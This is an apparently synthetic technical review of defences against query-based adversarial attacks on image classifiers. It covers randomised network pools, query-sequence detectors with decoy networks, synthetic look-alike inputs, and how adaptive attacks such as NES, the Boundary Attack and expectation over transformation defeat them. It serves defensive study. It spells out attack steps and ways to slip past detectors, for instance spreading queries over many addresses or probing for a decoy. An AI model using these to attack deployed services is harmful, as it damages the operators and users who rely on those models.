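# Defending models against adversarial queries with random computation, query-sequence detection and synthetic look-alike inputs

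## How attackers learn from a model's answers, and a three-part defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. In an example from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), a network recognises the tiger cat in a photograph, but after small, specific changes to the pixel values it labels the picture a bus, while a person still sees the same cat. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers demonstrated the weakness on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found that they could produce adversarial examples for neural networks by following the model's gradient. The taxonomy lists only a few kinds of defence that have held up, and those reduce accuracy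 or require a lot of computation.

Many companies host a model on their own servers and let customers send inputs and read the answers. In a query attack, an attacker uses this access to study the model without having a copy of it, sending thousands of slightly different images and watching how the answers change. *Strategies to architect AI Safety* (Rajagopal and Nirmala, June 2019) proposed combining three defences: randomise the computation behind each answer, watch the sequence of queries for signs of an attack, and classify a synthetic look-alike of the input instead of the input itself. Other researchers have developed these ideas mostly separately.

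### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give a definition that covers most of the field. Take an image $x$ whose $d$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1, with correct class $y$, and write $f_k(x)$ for the score that the model gives to class $k$. Then $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_{k} f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d.$$

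The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a chosen distance. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ distance limits the straight-line length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate most of it on a few pixels. A common choice for photographs is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 0.05$, about 13 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The budget has to be small because a large enough change would alter what the picture shows, and the model would then be right to change its answer. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

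The definition above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack must make the model output a class the attacker has chosen. This is harder, so query counts for the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and code, so they can compute exactly how the model's error changes with each pixel. They can then use ordinary gradient ascent, starting from the clean image and repeatedly stepping in the direction that increases the error, clipping the result back inside the budget after each step. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. NIST also recognises gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

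How much an answer reveals depends on the service. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to the classes. In a label-only (or "decision-based") attack, the attacker sees only the winning class. Real services have offered both kinds of answer, as well as intermediate ones. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites Google's Cloud Vision service, which at the time returned confidence scores for some of the top labels, and Google Photos, which returned labels without scores.

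An attacker can also build an adversarial example without querying the target. Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, even one with a different architecture or training data. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the result to the target. This takes little effort but is unreliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on the image service Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, call such attacks "zero-query" and concede that monitoring queries cannot catch them. The name is not always accurate, since some attackers query the target to label the substitute's training data, but those queries can be varied images that need not resemble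 the image under attack.

### Estimating a gradient from answers

A black-box attacker cannot compute the model's gradient directly, but can estimate it by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the score changes. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, estimating a single gradient this way takes 536,406 queries, two for each of the 268,203 pixel values. To avoid this, Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing method for optimising functions without derivatives.

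Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the class the attacker wants. One round of the attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker draws $n/2$ random noise images, each pixel value from a standard normal distribution, and adds the negative of each one to the list. Call the resulting $n$ noise images $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$.
2. The attacker queries the model at every point $x+\sigma\delta_i$, where $\sigma$ is a small number.
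3. The attacker multiplies each noise image by the score it earned and averages:

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[F] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,F(x+\sigma\delta_i).$$

4. The attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that the estimate gives for raising $F$, clips the image back inside the budget, and starts again from the new image.

For a noise image and its negative, the difference $F(x+\sigma\delta)-F(x-\sigma\delta)$ is roughly $2\sigma$ times the slope of $F$ along $\delta$. Each pair of queries therefore measures the slope in one random direction, and the average tends to point in directions that raise the score. Ilyas and colleagues used $n=50$, so they measured 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. This estimate is very rough, but it only has to point towards a higher score more often than not, and the attacker can repeat it a few hundred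 times.

The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images against Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and randomly chosen target classes. It took a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 gradient estimates.

Without scores, the same approach needs far more queries. The attacker starts from a picture of the target class and works back towards the original. To replace the missing probability, the attacker adds small random noise to the current image many times and records how well the target label survives. With the published settings, each substitute score takes 50 queries, so a gradient built from 50 of them takes 2,500. The median rose to 2.7 million queries, and the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images.

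### Walking along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack for the label-only case. It starts with an image that the model already labels differently from the clean image, typically pure random noise, and moves it closer to the clean image while keeping the label different. Most attacks work in the opposite direction, starting with the clean image and changing it until the label flips.

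At each step the attacker draws random noise, scales it to a small fraction of the current distance from the clean image, and projects the result so that the new point is exactly as far from the clean image as the old one. The attacker then queries the model. If the label is still wrong after this sideways move, the attacker makes a smaller move straight towards the clean image and queries again. If the label is still wrong, the new point replaces the old one; otherwise the attacker discards it and draws new noise. Over many steps the image drifts along the decision boundary, the surface where the model's label changes, towards a point close to the clean image.

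The attacker also uses the answers to set the step sizes. Close up, a smooth boundary looks flat, and about half the sideways moves from a point on a flat boundary should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the local curvature, and the attacker shortens them. The inward step shrinks in a similar way as the image gets closer, and the attack has converged when that step is practically zero.

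On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries on average to converge. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 evaluations of the same network and 37 gradients. The Boundary Attack used only the model's labels but found perturbations about as small as those found by white-box attacks. An attacker who only wants an image that looks right to a person can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the picture was clearly a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the model still classified it as a dalmatian.

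### Why the queries resemble one another

Both attacks work by sending huge numbers of nearly identical images. A gradient describes the model only very close to a point, so NES has to sample there. Ilyas and colleagues set $\sigma = 0.001$, which typically shifts a pixel by a quarter of one brightness step. The Boundary Attack yields information only where the label might change, because deep inside either region the model returns the label the attacker expected. Chen, Carlini and Wagner add that each round moves the image only a little, so successive rounds also lie close together. Their detector exploits this pattern by comparing every query with stored earlier ones.

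The number of queries was also a practical obstacle. Clarifai charged more than $2.40 per 1,000 predictions in 2018, so a label-only NES attack would have cost roughly $6,500 per image. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision service allowed in 2019, the same attack would take 25 hours.

Later attacks need far fewer queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also stays at the boundary, but it estimates the gradient's direction from all the answers there, including those the Boundary Attack discards. With 1,000 queries it matched a success rate that the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues is score-based and uses no gradient. It recolours a randomly placed square of pixels by as much as the budget allows and keeps the change if it weakens the correct class. An untargeted attack on ResNet-50 at $\epsilon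 = 0.05$ needed 73 queries on average. In 2025 NIST wrote that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

On one undefended network, VGG-16-BN, the Square Attack needed a median of one query, because the vertical stripes it starts with were often sufficient. A defence that looks for a sequence of queries has none to detect in those cases.

### The Dynamic Neural Defence

Rajagopal and Nirmala called their design the Dynamic Neural Defence. Its main parts correspond fairly well to the three things a query attack relies on: answers that all come from the same function, freedom to keep sending queries, and control over the exact pixels the classifier processes.

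The first part picks a network at random from a pool for every inference, though a randomly chosen ensemble or path of computation would also fit the design. This is meant to stop the attacker from estimating the gradient. It might work against NES, which relies on tiny differences between the answers at neighbouring points. If two different networks produce those answers, much of the difference has nothing to do with the noise the attacker added. Brendel and colleagues had already observed in 2017 that random elements inside a model severely impede score-based gradient estimates, although they expected label-only attacks to cope better. Rajagopal and Nirmala wanted to build the pool by neural architecture search, an automated search over network designs, and to select networks between which adversarial examples transfer poorly, because choosing at random doesn't help if one image fools the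 whole pool.

The second part is a detector that watches the sequence of images arriving from one IP address, with the aim of preventing an attacker from making a series of queries undisturbed. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence item by item and retains information from earlier items. It is less clear what the detector should look for. Rajagopal and Nirmala name the fast gradient sign method, but that is a white-box attack, which takes a single step along a gradient computed from the weights. An attacker who can run it doesn't need to send the target a sequence of queries. The idea makes more sense if the detector looks for attackers who estimate the gradient through queries and then step along its sign, as NES does. Tracking a single IP address is also a weakness, because an attacker can spread queries over many addresses. Chen, Carlini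 and Wagner tied their own detector to user accounts for a similar reason, on the assumption that each new account costs the attacker something.

Once the detector raises an alarm, a decoy network answers the attacker's queries, so the attacker learns about the decoy's boundary instead of the real model's. Meanwhile, the defender can study the attack. A decoy also has an advantage over blocking the account, because a blocked attacker knows at once which query triggered the alarm. After a false alarm, however, an honest customer would unknowingly get the decoy's answers, and Rajagopal and Nirmala do not say how good those answers should be.

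The last part of the defence replaces the attacker's image with synthetic look-alikes. It first runs the image through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to turn corrupted images into clean ones, to remove the perturbation. A variational autoencoder (VAE) then compresses the result into a short code, with some randomness, and generates new images from it that resemble the original. The classifier processes only these variants, so the attacker no longer controls the exact pixels it receives. If the perturbation does not survive the compression, the attack fails. The randomness of the variants also makes it harder for the attacker to trace how a change in the input affects the answer. This kind of defence needs a generator good enough to preserve what the picture shows while removing what the attacker added.

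The detector and the decoy are almost useless against a transfer attack, because the attacker may send only one finished adversarial example. The varied pool and the look-alikes could still help.

The three-part defence is a proposal. The paper's "Results" section contains only a table of ideas and a diagram of the architecture. Rajagopal and Nirmala report no dataset, trained model, attack or false positive rate (the share of harmless queries that a detector flags), so the paper gives no evidence on whether each part works alone or whether the parts help or hinder each other when combined. That evidence has to come from work on the separate ideas. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), lists all three as separate techniques among the defences that operate when a model answers a query, under the names "dynamic inference", "adversarial data detection"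 and "data denoising/purification".

### How much to assume the attacker knows

A test of a defence means little unless the testers specify what the attacker knows about it. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one, and it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The attacks failed because the training had the side effect of pushing the final probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanished. Attackers who understood this took the gradient one stage earlier, before the conversion to probabilities, and their success rate returned to almost 100%. Distillation had mostly hidden the gradient and had hardly moved the decision boundary. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks, the adversarial examples it found were barely further from the originals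 than with undistilled networks on handwritten digits, and about one and a half times as far on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

An adaptive attack is one designed by someone who knows how the defence works. NIST describes a long history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. It cites one team that got past 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, and an earlier team that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. It advises evaluating every defence against strong adaptive attacks.

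For a randomised defence, there is a good case for assuming that the attacker knows the design but not the random choices. A design is difficult to keep secret because employees know it, companies publish it, and patient probing reveals a lot of it. Once it is out, replacing it may take months. The system makes a new random draw for each query after the query arrives, so the attacker cannot know the draw in advance, and learning one draw does not help with the next. Cryptographers make the same distinction between a public algorithm and a secret key.

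Each of the other two assumptions gives a misleading result. If the attacker knows the draws, the random pool reduces to one known network at every query. An ordinary white-box attack will usually beat that network, so the test doesn't measure what the randomness contributed. If the attacker does not even know that the answers are random, an attack built for a fixed model may fail only because it treats noise as signal, and the defence looks stronger than it would against an attacker who averages over the randomness. An attacker who knows the design will average by repeating queries or gradient computations over many draws until the randomness cancels, a technique known as expectation over transformation.

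The same standard applies to the rest of the Dynamic Neural Defence. An attacker who has read the paper knows that the detector follows one address at a time, and can send queries from several. Such an attacker can also train a VAE and look for perturbations that survive it, or keep a few images with known answers to check whether a decoy has taken over. None of this requires the deployed weights. How much access to the weights to assume depends on whether the defence claims to withstand white-box attacks or only black-box ones. The random choice of network must also be truly unpredictable. According to NIST, an attacker who controls a system's source code could tamper with its random number generator. That attacker would then know each choice of network before the system made it.

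## Choosing at random which network answers

The Dynamic Neural Defence uses the simplest way to vary the computation behind an answer, which is to draw one network at random from a pool for each query. A query takes no more computation than it would with a single model, but the defender has to train and store the whole pool. The defender can reduce this training and storage by keeping several trained versions of each block of layers and drawing one version per block. Five blocks with three versions each give 243 paths from fifteen trained blocks.

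A defender can also keep one set of weights and randomize the computation as it runs. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes three such methods. Defensive dropout switches off neurons at random, each with the same probability, during both training and use. Another method adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer. Stochastic activation pruning also switches off neurons, but is less likely to switch off those with large outputs. Researchers broke stochastic activation pruning, found a mistake in their own attack, and then broke the defense again.

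### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, designed the method for networks that are already trained. Take one layer, with neuron outputs (activations) $h_1,\dots,h_m$. The defence gives each activation a probability in proportion to its size,

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}|h_k|},$$

and draws from the layer $r$ times with replacement. It sets any activation that never comes up to zero. It divides each of the others by its chance of coming up at least once, $1-(1-p_j)^r$. The same procedure then runs on the next layer.

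In a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 draws, an activation of average size survives about 63% of the time, and dividing it by that probability makes it 1.58 times larger when it does. An activation five times the average survives 99% of the time. The network therefore keeps most of what it relies on, so the method needs no retraining. The division also keeps the expected value of every activation equal to its original value. With many more draws, almost nothing drops out and the defence has little effect, while far fewer draws reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

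On CIFAR-10, an undefended network fell from 89.8% accuracy to 66.3% when the attacker could change each pixel value by one brightness step out of 256. Dhillon and colleagues reported that pruning made networks more robust. It also seemed to help a network that had already been trained on adversarial examples, adding almost 8 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by 16 or 32 brightness steps, while lowering accuracy on clean images by about one point. They considered an attacker who knew about the pruning and averaged over it, but most of their tests allowed that attacker only one step of the attack.

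### What averaging recovers

A random draw hides the path that the computation will take for the next query, and with it the exact gradient along that path. It does not hide how the model behaves on average. Write $L(x,\omega)$ for the model's error on image $x$ when the random choices come out as $\omega$. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average error instead of the error of any single draw:

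$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[L(x,\omega)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\nabla L(x,\omega)\big]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla L(x,\omega_k).$$

The first equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. A white-box attacker runs a private copy of the defence, averages the gradient over $K$ fresh draws, takes a step, and repeats with new draws. The attacker does not need to know which draw the real system will make.

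Averaging the gradient over $K$ draws works because the part that changes from draw to draw tends to cancel, and its length shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. If this random part is three times as long as the average gradient in one draw, the gradient from that draw has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.32 with the true average, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. Averaging five draws raises the similarity to 0.60, ten to 0.73 and twenty to 0.83. Errors also cancel from one step to the next, so a hundred steps with five draws each can do better than these figures suggest.

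It is difficult for a defender to make the draws so different that their average is useless to an attacker, because every draw still has to classify ordinary images correctly, and networks that do this tend to have a lot in common. An attacker without the weights has a harder job, since each extra draw requires another query. The defence of adding noise to answers relies on the need for these extra queries.

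### Resizing, pruning and a corrected attack

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. They assumed an attacker who knows the weights and the distribution of the random choices, but not which choices are drawn. Seven of the nine defences relied on making gradients hard to use, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

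One of the seven defences, by Xie and colleagues, scales each 299-pixel square image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros at a random position to fill a 331-pixel square before classifying it. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues attacked a small fixed set of them at once, which left 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack over a much larger set computationally impossible. But an attacker only needs to sample new combinations at each step. Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$, about eight brightness steps, and made the classifier assign every image to the wrong class they had chosen for it. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

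For pruning, they averaged ten draws per step and reported 9% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explained that these figures were not for the real defence. Dhillon's team had averaged the network's output over many passes before choosing a class, and Carlini's re-implementation left this out. To bring clean accuracy back up to about 83%, he had to double the number of draws per layer. An activation of average size then survived about 86% of the time instead of 63%, so the network was much less random.

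The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version, with outputs averaged over 100 passes. It reached the chosen class less than half the time, even with more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then ran a transfer attack, using adversarial examples built on the original, unpruned network, and 70% of them worked on the pruned one. An attacker who can compute gradients through the defence should do at least as well as one who ignores it, so the white-box attack's lower success rate meant that it was getting stuck. They then ran the pruned network forwards as usual but took every gradient from the unpruned network, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

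Pruning makes this substitution unusually easy because it preserves the expected value of each activation. The unpruned network is therefore a good approximation to the average of all the pruned ones, and its gradient contains no sampling noise. The defender's averaging over 100 passes also brings the deployed model closer to a fixed function. Pruning did fail, but not to the attack usually credited with breaking it. EOT estimates the average gradient, but the estimate may still be too noisy to follow or may lead the attack to a point where it stops making progress. A failed EOT attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

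### Two networks, five tries

A pool of complete networks might do better than pruning, since its members need not be variations on a single model. Suppose the system picks between two networks, A and B, with a fair coin. For a given photograph, the attacker has one perturbation that fools only A and another that fools only B, and no perturbation within the budget fools both. Either perturbation then works half the time. The attacker could fool either network every time if it were used alone, so choosing at random halves the attacker's success rate.

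This benefit shrinks quickly if the attacker can try again. With a 1/2 chance of success per try, the probability that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is $1-(1/2)^5 = 31/32$, or 96.9%. Whether that matters depends on the application. Someone uploading a banned picture to a website can probably resend it, and one success may be enough. The defender could use a secret key to choose the network based on the image, so that identical pictures always go to the same network, but the attacker could then get a new draw by changing a single pixel.

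If some perturbation fools both networks, the attacker sends that one and succeeds every time, so randomising gains nothing. In a larger pool where every member is equally likely to answer, if the best perturbation fools a share $q$ of the networks, at least one of $t$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^t$. With ten networks and no perturbation that fools more than one, the attacker has a 10% chance of success with one try and 41% with five, and needs 22 tries to pass 90%.

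This also helps interpret the strict test that Athalye and colleagues used. A perturbation that fools half the draws would fool ten out of ten only about once in a thousand attempts. With random resizing, every image passed the test, so each image's perturbation must have fooled nearly all the draws. That defence had thousands of combinations, but for the attacker they behaved almost like a single network.

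### Making the pool disagree

Rajagopal and Nirmala wanted low transferability between pool members for this reason. Transferability is usually measured by building an adversarial example on A and trying it on B. This test is useful but weaker than the defence needs. An attacker who knows the pool will search for a perturbation that fools A and B together, and may find one even if examples built on A alone hardly ever work on B. A pool selected for low transfer rates could still have $q$ close to 1 against a joint attack.

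Rajagopal and Nirmala never ran their architecture search, so they have no transfer rates to show whether it can find networks that fail differently. The success of transfer attacks gives some reason to doubt that it can, since networks with different layouts may well pick up the same fragile cues when trained on the same photographs and labels. Replacing the pool every few weeks, which security engineers call a moving-target defence, has the same problem if the new networks share the old ones' weaknesses.

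The other option is to train the networks to disagree under attack. Ordinary training can make them too similar. Dhillon and colleagues found that dropout gave little protection, even when used in both training and testing, and suspected that training had made all the thinned-out networks compute much the same thing. The networks need to agree on clean images but make different mistakes under attack, so training has to reward that difference explicitly. Pinot and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). They start with one classifier, work out the best attack on it, and train a second classifier to respond to that attack. The system then chooses between the two at random.

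### The case from game theory

The coin toss between A and B is a small zero-sum game in which the defender picks a network and the attacker picks a perturbation. An attacker who can predict the defender's choice can always win, but randomising limits the attacker to winning half the time. Choosing among fixed options with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Pinot and colleagues proved that a mixture of two classifiers can strictly outperform any deterministic classifier.

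The result depends on the attacker's incentives. According to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), by Meunier and colleagues, it concerns "regularized" adversaries, who are rewarded for errors but penalised for their attacks. Suppose the penalty for an attack is 0.6 times the reward for a success. Against one predictable network the attack always succeeds, for a net gain of 0.4. When a coin flip chooses between two networks, the attack succeeds half the time and loses 0.1 on average, so a rational attacker leaves the image alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) had reached a similar conclusion for games in which the attacker's gains do not equal the defender's losses, where the defender does best by randomising the detection threshold.

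Meunier and colleagues let both sides randomise and showed that the game has no duality gap. This means the defender can achieve the same result, or come arbitrarily close, whether they commit to their probabilities before or after the attacker does. A defence with a public design therefore loses nothing by publishing its probabilities, as long as the draws stay secret. However, even the best mixture is poor if every available classifier shares the same weaknesses. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) adds that the guarantee from Pinot's team assumes an attacker with a deterministic strategy, and that methods which only inject noise into a network generally have no such theory. Randomised smoothing, which votes over noisy copies of the input, is an exception.

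Most security tests give the attacker a fixed budget and impose no penalty for using it. Under these conditions, a short argument shows that for problems with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the random one. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues on the role of randomisation alongside the work of Pinot's and Meunier's teams.

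Suppose the classes are cat and dog, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers "dog". For a picture of a cat, let $M$ be the highest value of $h$ that the attacker can reach within the budget, so the attack succeeds with probability $M$. A fixed rule could instead answer "dog" whenever $h(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. The attacker beats this rule exactly when $M>\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, the attack again succeeds with probability $M$. The same argument applies to pictures of dogs. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed rules are therefore exactly as vulnerable as the random classifier, so at least one of them is at least as robust.

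With networks A and B, one such rule is to answer "dog" if either network does. When no perturbation fools both networks, this rule protects every dog picture and no cat pictures, so with equal numbers of each, the attacker again succeeds on half. Repeated tries don't help, because the rule gives the same answer every time. After five tries, the attacker would succeed on 96.9% of pictures against the random pair, but still only 50% against the fixed rule. The fixed rule's disadvantage is that it has to run both networks for every query. On this argument, the advantage of a random pool is that it needs less computation, at least for two classes and an attacker who faces no penalty for attacking.

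### Attacks built for random ensembles

Dbouk and Shanbhag tested the mixture from Pinot's team in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). They concluded that existing adaptive attacks made such ensembles look more robust than they were, and that their own attack, ARC, compromised the defence. They still thought the idea was worth pursuing, partly because running one network per query puts little load on the hardware, but they called for defences with provable guarantees.

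Averaging gradients is the standard way to handle randomness, but it can overestimate the robustness of a pool of networks. Suppose that moving an image to the left fools network A, moving it to the right fools network B, and the two gradients are equal and opposite, so they average to zero. An attacker who follows the average leaves the image unchanged and fools neither network, so the measured robust accuracy on that image is 100%. A step in either direction would have fooled one network and succeeded on half the queries. The average error is different from the share of networks fooled, and when the pool is small, an attacker can try to increase that share directly by going through the networks one by one.

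The result also bears on whether diversity training works. Pinot's method trains the second network to withstand the attack that beats the first, but some other perturbation may still beat both. Closing that gap would require attacking the finished mixture, adding or retraining a network in response, and repeating this until new attacks fail, which takes far more computation than training two networks.

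### Two recent claims

In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift the input image by a few pixels in each direction and run every shifted copy through most of the network. They realign the resulting features, average them, and classify the average. Shifts of up to three pixels produce 49 copies. The method could sample the shifts at random, but the experiments use every shift in the range, so the attacker has nothing random to guess.

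In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the weights and computed gradients through every shifted copy, so the average gradient was exact rather than estimated from samples. The test used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which is white-box gradient ascent within a budget. After 100 steps of PGD, the network alone kept 46.37% accuracy. With the shifts, it kept 55.17% against an attacker who ignored them and 52.39% against one who accounted for them. The shifts therefore add about six points against an attacker who accounts for them, and the rest of the accuracy comes from adversarial training.

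Lao and colleagues also tested the defence against AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and it raised accuracy from 44.11% to 49.78%. They give no figure for an adaptive version of AutoAttack. In their other tests, attacks that accounted for the shifts lowered the defence's accuracy by 2.2 to 2.8 points. A similar drop here would leave an improvement of about three points. Their most striking result is for an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions, where the defence raised accuracy under PGD from 0.03% to 65.38%. They give no adaptive figure for this result either, and the pruning case is a good reason to want one.

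They argue that the extra time and memory an adaptive attack needs help protect the model. The attack took eight times as long on CIFAR-10, and for a single ImageNet-sized picture it needed 10.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 346 megabytes. This seems a weak defence, because many graphics cards have that much memory, and an attacker who lacks it can process the copies one at a time and add up their gradients. Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that slowing an attack down does not make a model more robust.

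Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, make a bolder claim. Their network has oscillators in place of ordinary neurons, each a small rotating vector that pulls its neighbours into step, and the oscillators start from random positions at every query. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then learns the labels. It never trains on adversarial examples. These are the CIFAR-10 results at $\epsilon = 8/255$:

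| Attack | Draws averaged per gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.81% |
| Square Attack (sees only scores) | – | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, version for random models | 20 | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 5 | 76.10% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | – | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues used five random draws in their PGD attack, which may have been too few. They varied the number of steps, and accuracy fell from 79.80% at ten steps to 76.10% at a hundred, but they did not vary the number of draws. The usual check is to increase the draws until accuracy stops falling. AutoAttack with twenty draws gave nearly the same result as PGD with five, which is mildly reassuring, although the two attacks differ in other ways. A more informative experiment used a version of the network with the randomness switched off and slightly different training settings, which scored 76.81%. Too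 few samples cannot explain that score, because this version has no random draws to average. The score also suggests that the random starting positions contribute little to the robustness.

The transfer attack is more worrying. It used nothing from the oscillator network, yet did more damage than either white-box attack. An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so robust accuracy at this budget is at most 70.59%. The closest competitor in Habibi and colleagues' comparison, a defence that cleans images before classifying them, scored 71.29% under AutoAttack. The claimed lead of 5.34 points may therefore not be real, though they did not run the same transfer attack on that competitor. They take the Square Attack's weak result as a sign that the gradients are informative, and acknowledge that the transfer result means stronger attacks may exist.

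The same warning sign appeared before activation pruning was broken a second time, and a similar follow-up is possible here. When Habibi and colleagues changed the oscillators from two dimensions to four, accuracy on clean images rose to 92.06% and accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. They think the two-dimensional version is robust because its oscillators are more tightly coupled, but its gradients may just be harder to follow. The four-dimensional network is closely related and its gradients clearly work, so adversarial examples built on it would make a much harder transfer test than examples from a ResNet-50.

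## Adding noise to mislead attackers who only see answers

An attacker who only sees answers needs extra queries to average out randomness. Even a little noise can require many of them, because a query attack compares answers that are nearly the same. In the Square Attack, one recoloured square may lower the correct class's score by only a percentage point or two. Noise added to the network's hidden features also changes the final scores. If this random change is larger than the drop, the attacker can't tell whether the square helped.

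### How many repeats cancel the noise

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the scores of two images, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each answer. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from query to query, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so it has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For a true difference of 0.02 and noise of 0.1, this is $\Phi(0.14)$, or about 56%, barely better than guessing.

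The attacker can send each image $K$ times and average the answers, which shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$:

$$P(\text{right sign})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{K}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad K=2z^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations that gives the reliability the attacker wants. In the example, 200 repeats of each query give $z=2$ and the right sign about 98% of the time. The number of repeats grows with the square of noise over signal, so doubling the noise or halving the difference makes the attacker send four times as many queries.

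Repeating each query makes an attack more expensive, but often still affordable. With 200 repeats, the Square Attack's average of 73 queries against an undefended ResNet-50 becomes 14,600, or about $35 at Clarifai's 2018 price. If the defender also has a detector, it can easily spot the same image being sent 200 times.

The attacker may not need 98% reliability. Suppose a share $g$ of the proposed changes help, each of the others does an equal amount of harm, and each comparison is right with probability $q$. The attacker makes progress on average if $gq>(1-g)(1-q)$, or $q>1-g$. When half the proposals help, 56% reliability, which requires no repeats, is enough for slow progress. When only one in ten helps, the attacker needs more than 90%, which takes about 82 repeats. The best number of repeats depends on the attack and how far it has progressed, so a test that tries only one number may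 miss it.

Attackers can also increase the signal by making larger changes to the image. For small changes, the score difference grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, so doubling the change helps as much as repeating each query four times as often, and it needs no extra queries. Attacks that probe with tiny changes, such as NES, are therefore the easiest to disrupt.

### Noise in the input or in hidden features

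Random Noise Defense (Qin and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to each image before the network processes it. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02 per pixel value, which is about 2.5 or 5 brightness steps. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds the noise to the outputs of hidden layers instead. Neither method requires retraining.

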